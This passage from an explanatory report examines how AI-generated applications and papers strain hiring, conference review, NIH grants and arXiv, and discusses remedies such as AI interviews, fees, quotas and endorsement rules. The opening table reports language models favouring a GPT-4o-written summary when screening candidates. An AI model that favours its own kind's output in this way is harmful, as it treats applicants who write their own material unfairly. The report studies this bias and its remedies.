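|---|---|---|---|
| No remedy | 91% | 90% | 86% |
| Instruction to ignore the author | 81% | 65% | 80% |
| Vote with two small models | 65% | 62% | 65% |

The instruction helped a lot with one model and only a little with the other two. Voting appears to work better, but random votes would achieve much of the same reduction. If the two small models voted at random, the panel would pick GPT-4o's summary about 71% of the time instead of 91%, because they would often outvote the third model. Xu and colleagues measured only the bias, so the panel may be fairer without being any better at finding good candidates. An employer could avoid the problem more directly by leaving out the summary and having the model compare work history and qualifications, although applicants can use AI to word those too.

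### An AI interviewer for 70,000 applications

Employers can interview applicants when their written applications all look good, but interviews take staff time. Some employers use asynchronous interviews, in which applicants answer set questions on a website without meeting anyone. According to *A Brave New World of Hiring* (Avery, Ip and colleagues, 2026), AI is now widely used to score the answers. Newer systems hold a conversation by converting the applicant's speech to text, having a language model write the next question, and reading it aloud.

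Jabarian and Henkel (2025), in *Voice AI in Firms*, tested such a system at PSG. The company received 70,884 applications between March and June 2025 for entry-level customer-service jobs in the Philippines, paying about $280 to $435 a month. Chance decided who would interview the 67,056 eligible applicants:

- an AI voice agent, for 40,103 of them
- a human recruiter, for 13,557
- whichever of the two the applicant chose, for 13,396

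The AI and the recruiters followed the same interview guide, covering up to 14 topics such as work experience, career goals and willingness to work shifts. The AI said at the start that it was an AI. After the interview, applicants took a half-hour test of English and reasoning. A human recruiter always reviewed the interview and test scores and made the decision, so the experiment tested AI only as an interviewer.

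PSG's recruiters did not expect much from it. Nearly half predicted that people interviewed by AI would be less likely to stay in the job, and 13% predicted the opposite. The results favoured the AI:

| Share of all applicants who | Human interviewer | AI interviewer |
|---|---|---|
| received an offer | 8.70% | 9.73% |
| started the job | 5.63% | 6.62% |
| were still employed a month later | 4.62% | 5.42% |

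For every 1,000 applicants, the AI interviews led to about ten more offers than human interviews, ten more people starting work and eight more still in the job after a month. Of those who accepted an offer, 73% started the job after an AI interview, compared with 69% after a human one. This suggests that recruiters were not simply more lenient towards people they had not met, because leniency should have made the extra hires more likely to drop out. *Voice AI in Firms* (Jabarian and Henkel, 2026), the newer version of the paper, reports no decline in the productivity of the people hired.

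Jabarian ran the study with PSG's cooperation and took an unpaid advisory post there afterwards. The researchers registered the design in advance, and PSG had no part in the analysis.

### More topics covered, and a longer wait for a decision

The transcripts suggest that the AI did well because it covered more topics. Half of its interviews covered at least ten, compared with a quarter of the recruiters' interviews. Recruiters more often ended a call early when an applicant failed some requirement, such as living near enough, which saved time but left less to judge. But about 7% of the AI's interviews broke down for technical reasons, and in 5% the applicant refused to go on talking to a machine.

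Recruiters trusted the AI's interviews less than their own. An interview score one standard deviation higher raised the chance of an offer by about 10 percentage points when a recruiter had conducted the interview, and by about 7 points when the AI had. Recruiters also gave the English test more weight after AI interviews. Employers on Freelancer.com similarly began to rely less on cover letters and more on reputation.

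Given the choice, 78% of applicants picked the AI interviewer over a human recruiter, perhaps because they could talk to it at any hour. Those who chose the AI had slightly lower test scores than those who chose a recruiter. In a survey that only 14% of invited applicants completed, people found the AI less natural than recruiters but rated the two kinds of interview about equally overall. About 3% of applicants interviewed by the AI reported gender discrimination, compared with 6% of those interviewed by recruiters. According to *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026), a review of AI recruitment systems, earlier studies of highly automated interviews found that applicants felt differently about their control over the conversation and its fairness.

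Among remote applicants who were eventually hired, the AI shortened the typical wait for a first interview from about 12 hours to 8 but lengthened the whole process from 19 days to 22. The typical wait for a decision after the interview rose from 2.6 days to 6.7, because the recruiters had to review recordings of interviews they had not taken part in.

Jabarian and Henkel estimate that a human interview costs $2.48 in a low-wage country and $6.37 in a high-wage one, while an AI interview costs $1.30 to $3.03, plus a one-off $10,000 to set up the system. At the high wage and the lowest AI price, an employer recovers the setup cost after 1,972 interviews. With Ashby's figure of about 291 applications per hire, interviewing every applicant at those prices would cost about $380 per hire with AI and $1,850 with recruiters. But these estimates leave out the time spent reviewing interviews. If a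 recruiter needed ten minutes for each transcript, 291 of them would take more than a working week, so an employer who interviews everyone with AI will soon want AI to judge the interviews too. The experiment offers no evidence on how well that would work.

### Customer service and other jobs

One reason PSG's case favours an AI interviewer is that customer-service staff talk to strangers on the phone in English, so a phone interview in English is partly a sample of the work. For an accountant or a nurse, a ten-minute conversation shows less of what the job requires, and a system is more likely to reward a way of speaking that has little to do with the work.

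PSG also had more openings than it could easily fill. Its recruiters offered a job to everyone they thought good enough, so better interviews could produce more offers. An employer with one vacancy could benefit from better interviews only by choosing a better person. The experiment does not show whether the AI helps recruiters rank strong candidates against each other. Staying for a month is also a modest test of a good hire, even in an industry where up to 60% of workers may leave each year.

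*Better Together* (2025) reports a randomised experiment with 36,862 applicants in which an AI interview replaced ordinary résumé screening as the first stage. Candidates who came through the AI interview were about 20 percentage points more likely to pass the final round. The researchers think the AI interview both attracted more motivated people and helped recruiters spot good ones. Part of the benefit may therefore come from the effort an interview takes, since someone who sends out hundreds of one-click applications may not bother to sit through an interview for each.

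### Scripts, stand-ins and interviews in person

An interview is informative only if the answers come from the applicant. Jabarian and Henkel list people who read from a script or repeat buzzwords among the problems a voice agent has to handle. Follow-up questions make a prepared script less useful, but they don't protect against software that listens to the conversation and shows the applicant a suggested answer within seconds. Unsupervised online tests have the same weakness. This matters at PSG because recruiters gave the English test more weight after AI interviews.

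An applicant may also be using someone else's identity. In July 2025 a US court sentenced Christina Chapman of Arizona to eight and a half years in prison for helping North Korean workers use stolen American identities to get remote jobs at more than 300 companies. She kept the employers' laptops at her home so the workers would appear to be in the United States. That fraud needed real people to do the interviews and the work, but convincing artificial voices and faces make it easier to hide who is speaking.

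Meeting candidates in person deals with both problems. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said in 2025 that the company would bring back at least one in-person round. Holding that round only at the end keeps costs down but lets some cheats through the earlier stages. Suppose that 15 of 300 applicants cheat, that cheating makes them three times as likely to reach the final ten, and that the in-person round always catches them. On average, between one and two of the ten finalists will be cheats. The employer wastes an hour or two interviewing them, and one or two honest applicants miss the final round.

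PSG's experiment suggests that applicants who turn up in person are much more likely to get an offer. About a quarter of its applicants came to one of its recruitment sites, and the rest applied online for phone interviews. Among walk-in applicants who had a human interviewer and complete scores, 38% got an offer. Including those who dropped out along the way, the figure was probably about 27%, which would leave only about 2% for remote applicants. These estimates are rough, and they don't show that in-person interviews caused the difference, since many remote applicants may never have answered the phone. Still, turning up in person signals interest in the job, because it takes effort that a chatbot can't replace and that people who really want the job are more willing to make.

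Applying in person is also easier for people who live nearby, have free time during the day and can pay the fare. PSG needed 26 sites in 19 cities, which a small employer or one hiring remote staff across a country could not match. One possible compromise comes from PSG's AI interviews. Walk-in applicants assigned to the AI spoke to it by phone at the recruitment site, so staff could see who was talking without spending ten minutes on each conversation. When given a choice, 69% of walk-in applicants picked the AI, a smaller share than among remote applicants.

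Referrals cost the employer less, because a current employee vouches for the applicant and has a reputation to lose. About 19% of PSG's applications came through referrals. Referrals shut out people who know nobody at the company, including many of the newcomers who have already lost the chance to stand out with a good letter. Work samples avoid that problem, but applicants can now hand a take-home task to an AI as easily as a cover letter. If the employer supervises the task, it must again pay for a site and staff.

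### Mobley v. Workday

Rejected applicants usually cannot tell whether software played a part in the decision. Reuters reports that there have been few lawsuits over AI in hiring partly for this reason and partly because it is difficult to sue over new technology. The main exception is *Mobley v. Workday*, which Derek Mobley filed in California in 2023. Mobley and four other plaintiffs over forty say they applied for hundreds of jobs through Workday and were almost always rejected without an interview, according to the court's *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (2025). The case also includes claims of race, sex and disability discrimination. Workday denies all the claims and says its software looks only at qualifications and makes no hiring decisions.

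In May 2025 Judge Rita Lin let the age claim go forward as a collective action, which other applicants could join. She found that the alleged use of Workday's AI to "score, sort, rank, or screen" applicants was enough of a common policy to allow this, Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* (2025) reported. She did not decide whether anyone had suffered discrimination. The court applies a lenient standard at this stage and a stricter one after the two sides have exchanged evidence, the law firm DWT (2025) explains.

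In June 2026 Lin ruled that California's discrimination law could cover applicants outside the state because Workday allegedly acted from its California headquarters (Claims Journal). She also allowed a claim that the software screens out disabled people through indirect signs such as employment gaps. Software that isn't given an applicant's age or health can still base its results on information associated with either.

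More than 15,000 people have joined the age claim. On November 10, 2026, Workday asked Lin to break up the collective and reject the plaintiffs' proposed wider classes, which it says could include millions of applicants. It argues that there is no evidence its AI scored most of the 15,000, and that only a job-by-job inquiry could show who rejected them and why. It also says applicants report the same rejections and silence from employers that had turned on the AI features as from those that had not (Bot Mutiny).

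That last argument proves little. When an opening draws hundreds of applicants, nearly all are rejected or hear nothing, whether or not the employer uses AI. A useful comparison would be between rejection rates for older and younger applicants of similar quality at the two groups of employers. Workday says the plaintiffs' expert could not make that comparison because the case data contain no ages. The hearing on both requests is on March 9, 2027. If the judge breaks up the collective, the 15,000 would have to sue individually, and few are likely to think it worth the expense.

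The outcome matters to employers as well as to Workday. The US employment regulator, the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, filed a brief supporting Mobley but has brought no case over an employer's use of AI, according to Seyfarth Shaw's *EEOC-Initiated Litigation* (2026). Courts are therefore settling who is responsible for a screening tool's mistakes mostly through private lawsuits.

### State, city and EU rules

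Since October 1, 2026, employers in Connecticut have not been able to defend themselves against a discrimination claim by pointing to their use of AI (Mills, 2026, *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims*). New York City requires a yearly bias audit of automated hiring tools and can fine employers up to $1,500 per violation per day, but a state audit in December 2025 criticised the city's enforcement.

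The New York audits compare results by sex and by race or ethnicity. A tool that favours AI-written résumés could pass easily, because people who write their own résumés are not a protected group. It might still harm older applicants if they use AI less, but an audit that leaves out age would not show this. Xu and colleagues want auditors to test for self-preference directly, and want employers to be required to disclose when they screen résumés with AI.

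The EU's AI Act treats systems that filter job applications or evaluate candidates as high-risk. Their makers will have to manage risks, keep technical records and design for human oversight, and employers will have to tell applicants when they use such a system. These duties were due to start in August 2026. An amendment in force since July 27 postponed them to December 2, 2027, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). Until then, EU applicants must rely mainly on discrimination law and data-protection law. Data-protection law restricts decisions made entirely by machine, but it applies less clearly when a recruiter reads only the top of a machine-ranked list.

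## Fees, quotas and endorsements: IJCAI, the NIH and arXiv

Employers, conferences and bounty programmes have mostly tried to sort submissions after they arrive. They can also restrict who submits, and how often, by charging a fee, limiting how often each person may submit, or requiring an established member to vouch for a new one. These rules work the same whether a person or a machine wrote the text. Since 2025, the AI conference IJCAI, the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) and the preprint archive arXiv have each adopted at least one of them.

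### A $100 charge at IJCAI

The International Joint Conference on Artificial Intelligence (IJCAI) met in Bremen in August 2026, jointly with its European counterpart, ECAI. According to IJCAI's *Primary Paper Initiative* (2025), each submission to the main, survey and special tracks cost $100, but was free if none of its authors appeared on another submission.

An author with one paper pays nothing. An author with two pays $100 for each, and every further paper adds $100, up to $800 at the conference's limit of eight papers per author. Co-authors can split the fee, but a student with a single paper has to pay if the supervisor's name is on another one. The waiver takes no account of income, and $100 is a quarter of a month's pay for a student who earns $400 a month.

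If an acceptance is worth $2,500 to an author after the cost of attending, a $100 fee deters only authors who put their chances below 4%. For a second paper that adds $200, the threshold is 8%. IJCAI accepted 13.5% of submissions, so on these numbers the fee would discourage only submissions of papers with clearly below-average odds. The effect depends on authors' own estimates of their chances, and the fee does not deter authors whose laboratory pays it.

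IJCAI promised all the proceeds to its reviewers, as discounts on conference registration. According to IJCAI's *PPI Reviewer Benefits*, reviewers who did everything on time and took on extra papers could register free. Those who delivered at least five acceptable reviews on time and joined the discussion got half off, and those who delivered three or four got a quarter off. At IJCAI's early price of $1,030 for non-members, half off is $515, or about $100 for each of five reviews. The fees from eleven papers cover one free registration. The discounts are non-transferable, so they are worth nothing to a reviewer who can't travel to the conference.

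Submissions still rose, but apparently not by much. DFKI (2026), a German AI research centre, reported 858 acceptances from 6,342 submissions across all tracks, including demonstrations, which had no fee. MyHuiban's conference listing, *IJCAI 2026*, gives 5,404 submissions for 2025, so growth was 17% if the two counts cover similar tracks. AAAI's submissions had doubled a few months earlier, and ICML's more than doubled in 2026, according to Briefly's *How AI slop is causing a crisis in computer science*.

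The comparison suggests that the fee helped, but IJCAI also required every author to have an ORCID, an identifier for individual researchers. Some authors may have avoided the fee by sending their papers to another conference, whose reviewers then had to read them.

### Fees and refundable deposits

Economics journals have charged for submissions for decades, often a hundred dollars or more, and many also take months to reply. In *Submission Fees and Response Times in Academic Publishing*, the economist Christopher Cotton (2013) treated the wait as a second deterrent, which, like the fee, discourages authors who have little chance of acceptance. A fee also gives the journal money, while nobody benefits from the months an author loses by waiting. If all authors were alike, a journal would do better to charge a fee and reply quickly. But waiting hurts young academics with tenure deadlines most,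 and fees hurt authors without research budgets most, so a moderate amount of each can be better than a lot of either.

A refundable deposit, which curl considered and decided against, should be easier on good submitters than a fee, but only slightly so at a selective conference that returns the money only for accepted papers. An author with IJCAI's average chance of acceptance could expect to lose $86 of a $100 deposit, compared with all of a $100 fee.

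A conference could instead keep the deposit only when it desk rejects a paper. ICLR desk rejected about 4% of its 2026 submissions. If an honest author runs a 1% risk of desk rejection and a sender of fabricated papers runs a 50% risk, a $100 deposit costs the honest author $1 on average and the sender of fabricated papers $50. The honest author would still have to pay $100 upfront. The organisers would also earn money from each rejection, which invites disputes, whereas a flat fee like IJCAI's gives them no financial reason to reject a paper.

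### Postage paid in computation

In *Pricing via Processing or Combatting Junk Mail* (1992), the computer scientists Cynthia Dwork and Moni Naor proposed limiting junk mail with computation instead of a fee. Before sending an email, the sender's computer would have to solve a small puzzle based on the message and its recipient. The recipient's computer could check the answer almost instantly. If each puzzle took ten seconds, someone who sent twenty messages a day would hardly notice, but a junk mailer could send at most 8,640 a day from each computer.

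The weakness is that computing is cheap. At four cents per processor hour, 10,000 such messages cost about $1.10. A harder puzzle would raise that price but also slow down honest people with old computers. Ben Laurie and Richard Clayton added in *Proof-of-Work Proves Not to Work* (2004) that spammers could use hijacked computers and pay nothing.

Longer forms and compulsory essays used to limit submissions by taking up applicants' time, but a language model can now complete them for a few cents. Somebody also has to read the essays, whereas the recipient of Dwork and Naor's computational puzzle can check the answer with almost no effort.

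AI does not lower a $100 fee, and it doesn't give anyone a second legal identity or a reputation built on years of other people's judgments. That is why HackerOne's reputation thresholds still shut some people out. All three barriers have weaknesses. People can steal or rent identities, researchers with a good record can sell their names as co-authors, and a fee is a much smaller obstacle for a rich laboratory than for a poor one.

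### Six grant applications a year at the NIH

The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) now considers at most six applications per calendar year from each principal investigator, the scientist who leads a grant. The limit took effect on September 25, 2025, under the notice *Supporting Fairness and Originality in NIH Research Applications*. New applications, renewals, resubmissions and revisions all count, including those with several principal investigators. Training grants and conference grants are exempt, according to Ohio State University's *Annual limit on applications and AI use in grant proposals*.

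The NIH said that more investigators were submitting many applications, some perhaps written with AI, and that this unfairly strained review (WashU, *NIH Policy Notice*, 2025). One investigator had submitted more than 40 in a single round (Almeida, *NIH Just Capped Grant Applications at Six Per Year*, 2026). If three reviewers read each application, 40 applications require 120 readings, and the six allowed per year under the cap require 18.

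The same notice bars applications that AI has substantially developed. The NIH can enforce the limit by counting applications, but to enforce this rule it has to determine how someone wrote a text, a problem that conferences have not solved.

The six-application limit hurts most the honest scientists who depend on grants and apply often. If each application has a one-in-five chance, a scientist who submits six has a 74% chance of at least one award, compared with 89% for ten. The limit affects newcomers less, because few have more than six projects ready and the rule does not require a track record. However, a junior scientist may be unable to lead a project jointly with a senior one who has already submitted six applications.

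The limit's effect on the total number of applications is hard to determine because a federal government shutdown began on October 1, 2025, six days after the rule took effect, and disrupted the agency's deadlines and review meetings.

Journals have begun to set limits as well. The American Journal of Political Science's *New AJPS Submission Cap Policy* (2026) limits each person to three submissions in any twelve months, including co-authored ones, though each person can ask once a year to send a fourth. Submissions had risen 19% in a year, and one scholar had sent six manuscripts in four months.

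The editors argue that the limit will do little harm because, as far as they know, nobody has published more than three articles there within twelve months in recent years. ICLR defended its 20-paper limit similarly, noting that no author had more than 20 papers accepted. But a limit on submissions can still exclude papers that would have been accepted. If a journal accepts one paper in ten, an author who submits six equally good papers will seldom have more than one accepted, but that one is as likely to be the sixth as the first.

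### arXiv's four rules

arXiv is a free online archive where researchers post papers before peer review. Volunteer moderators check that a paper is on topic and looks like research, but do not judge whether it is right. In September 2016 arXiv received 9,869 submissions, in September 2024 it received 20,569, and in September 2026 it received 40,363, according to 闻 (2026). Its AI category grew more than sixfold in the last two of those years. By early 2026 moderators were rejecting more than 2,400 papers a month, five times as many as before (Briefly).

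The first of arXiv's four new rules, from October 2025, applies only to computer science. Review articles, which survey other people's work, and position papers, which argue for a view, must now pass peer review elsewhere before arXiv will post them. The Decoder reported that many of the reviews arXiv was receiving were little more than annotated bibliographies. The rule saves moderators time by relying on the judgement of journals and conferences, which are also receiving floods of submissions. Honest researchers who write reviews lose the main benefit of a preprint, which is that people can read it before peer review is over.

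The second rule concerns endorsement, in which an established author vouches that a newcomer belongs in the field. Most newcomers used to be able to skip this step if they had a university email address. Since January 21, 2026, the address alone is no longer enough, and first-time authors generally have to find an endorser. Finding one is easy for a doctoral student whose supervisor posts on arXiv, and hard for someone who works alone, has changed fields, or studies at a university where nobody posts there. Endorsers also take on part of the screening, because they have to decide how to handle requests from strangers.

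The third is a penalty that arXiv announced in May 2026, a one-year ban for authors who submit unchecked AI output. Its scientific director, Steinn Sigurðsson, set the threshold at "incontrovertible evidence of hallucinatory AI generation" (CERN Courier, 2026). This includes invented references and comments left behind by the model, such as an instruction to fill in the real numbers. As with ICLR's check for invented references, people can confirm the evidence, but only careless authors leave it. Research-integrity specialists doubted that arXiv could enforce the ban on a large scale (Times Higher Education, *Ban for authors submitting AI content 'welcome but unenforceable'*, 2026).

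The ban and the endorsement rule support each other. A year's exclusion is serious for a working scientist, but not for someone who can open a new account the next day. Having to find another endorser makes that harder.

The fourth rule took effect on October 1, 2026. Each person may make two submissions a month, in any field, and an older limit of three papers under consideration at once still applies. A rejected paper counts as one of the two submissions (闻). arXiv complained of thin papers and of "salami" papers, which split one piece of work into several. Moderators were also falling behind, which delayed good papers. Gooding (2026) describes a dispute over whether arXiv should apply the limit to everyone. Honest authors who write more than 24 papers a year have to wait or choose which ones to submit, and an author whose paper a moderator rejects by mistake loses one of that month's two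 submissions.

Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026) reported that arXiv received a record 42,152 submissions in October. That is 4.4% more than in September, or about 1% more per day, since October is a day longer. Growth over the previous two years had averaged just under 3% a month, so the first month under the cap shows no clear break. One month is too short to judge the cap, and a fairer test would compare this rise with the change from September to October in earlier years.

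Groups may also be able to get around the limit easily by taking turns to upload papers. Torres (2026), in *No. 028*, describes the limit as applying to each submitter. If arXiv counts only the person who uploads the paper, a group of five can post ten papers a month.

### Co-authors and the price of adding a name

Conferences usually count a paper toward every author's limit, which creates a different loophole. An author who has reached the limit can take their name off a minor paper and let the others submit it. *Want Better ML Reviews?* (2026) concludes that, without a penalty for poor submissions, caps may mostly change who is listed as an author without reducing the number of papers. IJCAI's fee has the same flaw, because removing a busy supervisor's name can make a paper free to submit.

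Counting every author also burdens junior ones, whose work may have to wait because their supervisor has no slots left. Shah (2026), in *How Many Submissions May an Author Make?*, proposes charging each author less for a paper with more authors. Dividing the charge equally would be too generous, since anyone could get a larger allowance by adding friends' names. Shah's rule instead charges each author of a paper with a authors

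f(a) = N₁/N∞ + (1 − N₁/N∞)/Hₐ, where Hₐ = 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/a.

N₁ is the number of papers that someone who always writes alone may submit, and also each author's budget. N∞ is a ceiling that nobody can pass, however many co-authors they add. If N₁ is 2 and N∞ is 20, an author may submit this many whole papers:

| Authors on each paper | Every paper counts in full | Equal shares | Shah's rule |
|---|---|---|---|
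| 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | 2 | 4 | 2 |
| 5 | 2 | 10 | 4 |
| 20 | 2 | 40 | 5 |

The formula comes from survey research on how readers divide credit among authors, in which the first of five authors gets about 44%. Under equal shares, someone who writes alone and adds four names to every paper could submit ten papers and get 4.4 papers' worth of credit, instead of the 2 they would get without the extra names. Under Shah's rule, the same trick yields four papers and 1.75 papers' worth of credit, which is less than 2. The rule discourages padding only if readers divide credit this way. A hiring committee that just counts the papers on a CV would still reward it.

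### Newcomers under a quota

Shah's rule treats a newcomer and a famous professor alike, but ICLR's does not. Its 2027 rules allow authors only one paper without a qualified reviewer among them. *Change the Funnel, Not Who May Submit* simulates this rule and two stricter ones for a conference about as selective as NeurIPS:

| Limit | Reviewing hours saved | Share of the best 3% of papers accepted | Share of blocked papers led by the newest authors |
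|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 91% | n/a |
| ICLR's rule for new authors | 4% | 89% | 76% |
| Every paper needs an author with a past acceptance | 10% | 84% | 68% |
| Lead authors send only their two best papers | 24% | 89% | 29% |

The newest authors make up 29% of the simulated authors, and a limit of two papers each affects them in proportion to that share. The rules based on past acceptance affect them more than twice as much as the limit does, and save much less work. Simulated authors with a past acceptance are only slightly more able than the rest, because the reviews of their accepted papers were unreliable.

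The model probably makes ICLR's rule look worse than it is. In the model, newcomers have the same range of ability as everyone else, but ICLR accepted papers with no author qualified to review only about half as often as others. The two-paper limit may look better than it is, because the model assumes that authors judge their own papers more accurately than a reviewer does, which may not be true of those who rely on a chatbot's praise.

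### Comparisons that would test these rules

Judging whether a rule worked requires knowing how many submissions would have come without it and how good the excluded ones were. A fall in submissions would not be enough evidence, since a conference that turned away a random quarter of its papers would cut its reviewing by a quarter without improving the quality of the rest.

Some of these rules allow a fair, if unplanned, comparison. arXiv restricted review articles only in computer science, so anyone can compare how their numbers changed there after October 2025 with how they changed in physics or mathematics. The NIH could compare scientists who used to send more than six applications with those who sent five or six. If the first group's awards fell no more than the second's, the extra applications had been adding little. The NIH could also check whether the first group's colleagues began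 to submit more.

If the number of authors with exactly one IJCAI paper jumped from 2025 to 2026 while the number of papers kept growing, authors were probably removing names to avoid the fee. IJCAI has promised to assess the results. A conference could also run a randomized trial, waiving the fee for half of institutions and comparing how many second and third papers each half submits and how reviewers rate them.

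Excluded papers are harder to study because most are never submitted. A journal could ask authors who reach the limit to register the title of any paper they would have sent, then check a few years later where it appeared. It should count newcomers and authors from poorer countries separately, because a small fall in the total can hide a large fall in either group.

Outsiders can check ICLR most easily, because it publishes authors' names even on rejected papers. If far more newcomers' papers in 2027 have one experienced co-author who has never worked with the others, the rule for new authors has probably created a trade in authorship.

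## Where the contest between submitters and screeners can settle

Fees, quotas, reputation scores and penalties all affect whether a submitter decides a submission is worth sending. A small model of that decision gives the conditions for weak submitters to stay away. With a few additions, it also covers the other ways a flood can end.

### The decision to submit

Suppose that each attempt costs a submitter k, in time or money, and wins a prize R with probability p. Submitting pays if

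pR > k.

In a simple example, there are 100 strong candidates and 900 weak ones, and each accepted submission wins $500. The gatekeeper accepts half of the strong candidates' submissions and 2% of the weak ones', so an attempt is worth an average of $250 to a strong candidate and $10 to a weak one. If a submission takes $50 worth of effort, only the 100 strong candidates send one. If AI cuts that cost to $1, all 1,000 candidates do. The gatekeeper then has ten times as much to read, and 18 of the 68 winners are weak.

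Economists call the result at $50 a separating outcome, because strong and weak candidates behave differently and the gatekeeper learns something from the mere fact that a person has submitted. The result at $1 is a pooling outcome, in which everyone makes the same choice and that information disappears. With AI still at $1, a fee above $9, a prize below $50 or a weak candidate's chance below 0.2% would bring separation back:

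| Situation | Weak candidate's gain per attempt | Strong candidate's gain per attempt | Who submits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of $50 | −$40 | $200 | strong only |
| Cost of $1 | $9 | $249 | everyone |
| Cost of $1, plus a $10 fee | −$1 | $239 | strong only |
| Cost of $1, prize cut to $40 | −$0.20 | $19 | strong only |
| Cost of $1, weak chance cut to 0.1% | −$0.50 | $249 | strong only |

The fee costs each strong candidate $10, while the smaller prize costs each of them $230 and may lead professionals to do something else. Better checking costs strong candidates nothing, but the gatekeeper has to make over 90% fewer mistakes.

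The p in the condition is the submitter's own estimate, and people tend to overrate their work. *Submission quotas as self-screening when manuscript production is cheap* cites a survey at a large computer science conference in which the median author expected a 70% chance of acceptance, but the actual rate was about 25%. If weak candidates overrated their chances threefold, the fee would have to exceed $29.

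A fee also burdens some people more than others. The same paper compares a fee with a quota that produces the same number of submissions. Suppose each author has eight manuscripts, the conference can handle two per author, and half the authors feel any fee twice as strongly as the rest, perhaps because they pay it themselves. A fee high enough to bring the average down to two shuts that half out completely, and the others send four papers each. On a quality scale from 0 to 1, the submitted papers average 0.75, compared with 0.83 under a quota where everyone sends their best two. If all authors felt the fee equally, it would do better than the quota, since someone with four excellent papers could send them all. The quota depends on authors knowing which of their papers are best, and they seem to be fairly good at this. At ICML, authors' rankings of their own papers predicted later citations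 better than the reviewers' scores did.

### More submissions, more mistakes

That example held the 2% chance fixed, but a gatekeeper with limited hours has less time for each submission as more arrive. Suppose a weak candidate's chance rises in proportion to the number of submissions, from 0.2% when 100 arrive to 2% when 1,000 do. An attempt is then worth $1 to a weak candidate if only strong candidates submit and $10 if everyone does.

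Weak candidates stay out if submitting costs more than $10, and all of them submit if it costs less than $1. Between those figures, both outcomes are stable. At a cost of $5, a weak candidate should submit only if at least 500 people are submitting, so a programme with 150 submissions stays quiet and one with 600 becomes flooded. Preventing a flood therefore takes a smaller fee than ending one. If submitting with AI costs $1, a fee of a few cents would keep weak candidates out of a quiet programme, but ending a flood would take a fee of more than $9.

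Real candidates vary in ability, which would make the change more gradual. The example also assumes that the gatekeeper pays for every submission that gets through, as a bug bounty does. When the number of prizes is fixed, each new entrant lowers everyone else's chances, which discourages further entry.

*Grantmaking, Grading on a Curve, and the Paradox of Relative Evaluation* (Adda and Ottaviani) analyses that case for research grants. Applicants know how good their projects are, the panel judges this with some error, and the best-looking applications win. The weakest applicant's chance of winning equals the work of applying divided by the value of the grant, both measured in hours. In a survey the paper cites, scientists spent an average of 116 hours on an application. If a grant is worth 1,000 hours of work to the applicant, nobody with less than an 11.6% chance should apply. If AI cut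 the work to 12 hours, a 1.2% chance would be enough.

Noisier review makes success depend less on merit, so more people apply for the same grants. Adda and Ottaviani tested this on the European Research Council, which in 2014 began dividing its budget among all panels according to how many applications each attracted. They measured noise by how much reviewers at Norway's research council disagreed in each field. A field with one standard deviation more noise received about 0.4 standard deviations more applications and a correspondingly larger share of the budget. The measure assumes that the same fields are noisy at both funders.

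Their model has only one stable outcome when the number of grants is fixed. Competition discourages applications less when the panel funds a fixed share of them, because extra applications then bring extra awards. A conference that accepts about the same percentage every year fits this second case, while an employer with one vacancy fits the first.

Adda and Ottaviani treat noise as a property of the field. Bergstrom and Gross (2025), in *Will anyone review this paper?*, let it depend on the number of submissions, which creates a feedback loop. In the published version, Bergstrom and Gross (2026) describe how extra submissions exhaust the suitable reviewers, so journals turn to less qualified people or ask the same ones to do more, and how authors, seeing less accurate decisions, submit to journals that would otherwise be a stretch.

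The quality of accepted papers falls more slowly than noise rises. In *Can We Volunteer Out of the Peer Review Crisis?* (2026), a moderate increase in noise lowers quality by 14%, and a doubling lowers it by 22%. The extra errors fall mainly on borderline papers. ICLR fits the early part of the loop, since Arbuzov and colleagues estimate that it became more likely to reject its best papers as submissions grew. No case isolates the last step of the loop, because submissions would have risen with cheap AI even if reviewers had stayed as accurate as before.

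### Congestion without mistakes

A flood of submissions can do harm even when screeners judge quality perfectly. *Managing Congestion in Matching Markets* (Arnosti, Johari and Kanoria, 2021) models a job market in which screening always reveals whether an applicant is suitable, but not whether they have already taken another job. When applying takes little effort, people apply to many employers, and more of the applicants who pass screening turn out to be unavailable. If half the applicants are suitable and screening one costs a tenth of what a hire is worth, an employer should stop screening once fewer than one applicant in five is still available. In the model, some employers leave without screening anyone.

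When applicants outnumber jobs, they bear most of the waste, because they send many applications that nobody reads. With 14 applicants for every 10 jobs, applicants as a group keep at most half the value of the jobs. Making applications easier to send does not help, because people send more of them.

A limit on applications can make both employers and applicants better off once employers have begun to give up. Charging a fee or requiring a longer form can help employers just as much, but it leaves applicants worse off unless the platform returns the money or the longer form makes screening easier. Freelancer.com's monthly limits may be why applications did not jump when it introduced its AI Bid Writer. The model omits negotiation over pay, so it only roughly describes a site with bidding.

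### Rules that make submitters check

In Laszka and colleagues' model, hackers gain nothing by checking their findings unless a rule discourages invalid reports, so better checking tools alone would change nothing. Better search tools could make reports more reliable by raising the share of raw findings that are real, which is one possible explanation for the improvement at curl in spring 2026.

Laszka and colleagues compared three rules in a simulated programme where one finding in five is real:

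| Rule | Gain to the programme if all hackers check equally well | Gain if some check badly |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum accuracy | 70% | 31% |
| Limit on the number of reports | 55% | 13% |
| Deduction for each invalid report | 69% | 52% |

These gains assume the best setting of each rule. When hackers are equally good, the best minimum accuracy is 74%, which requires them to check 91% of their findings before sending any. The limit on reports is the riskiest rule, because a badly chosen limit can leave the programme worse off than no rule. Deductions do best when hackers differ, since each can decide how much checking is worthwhile. A deduction resembles the deposit that curl rejected, and it needs a bounty large enough to deduct from.

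All three rules can also discourage valid reports, especially when the bounty is low. They depend on linking a hacker's reports to one identifiable person, so platforms had to add identity checks.

### When reviewers use AI too

In most of these models, only submitters have AI or something like it. *Buying the Right to Monitor* (2026) includes both authors who polish their papers with AI and reviewers who can use it to produce a plausible report without assessing the paper. Below a critical level of AI capability, such reports are too unconvincing to be worth sending, and only conscientious people agree to review. Above it, some reviewers start to shirk, and a journal may find recruiting easier at that point and mistake this for good news. In a survey of ICML reviewers, 22.5% admitted breaking the conference's ban, which suggests that the temptation is real, although most of those who did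 probably did something milder than delegate the whole review.

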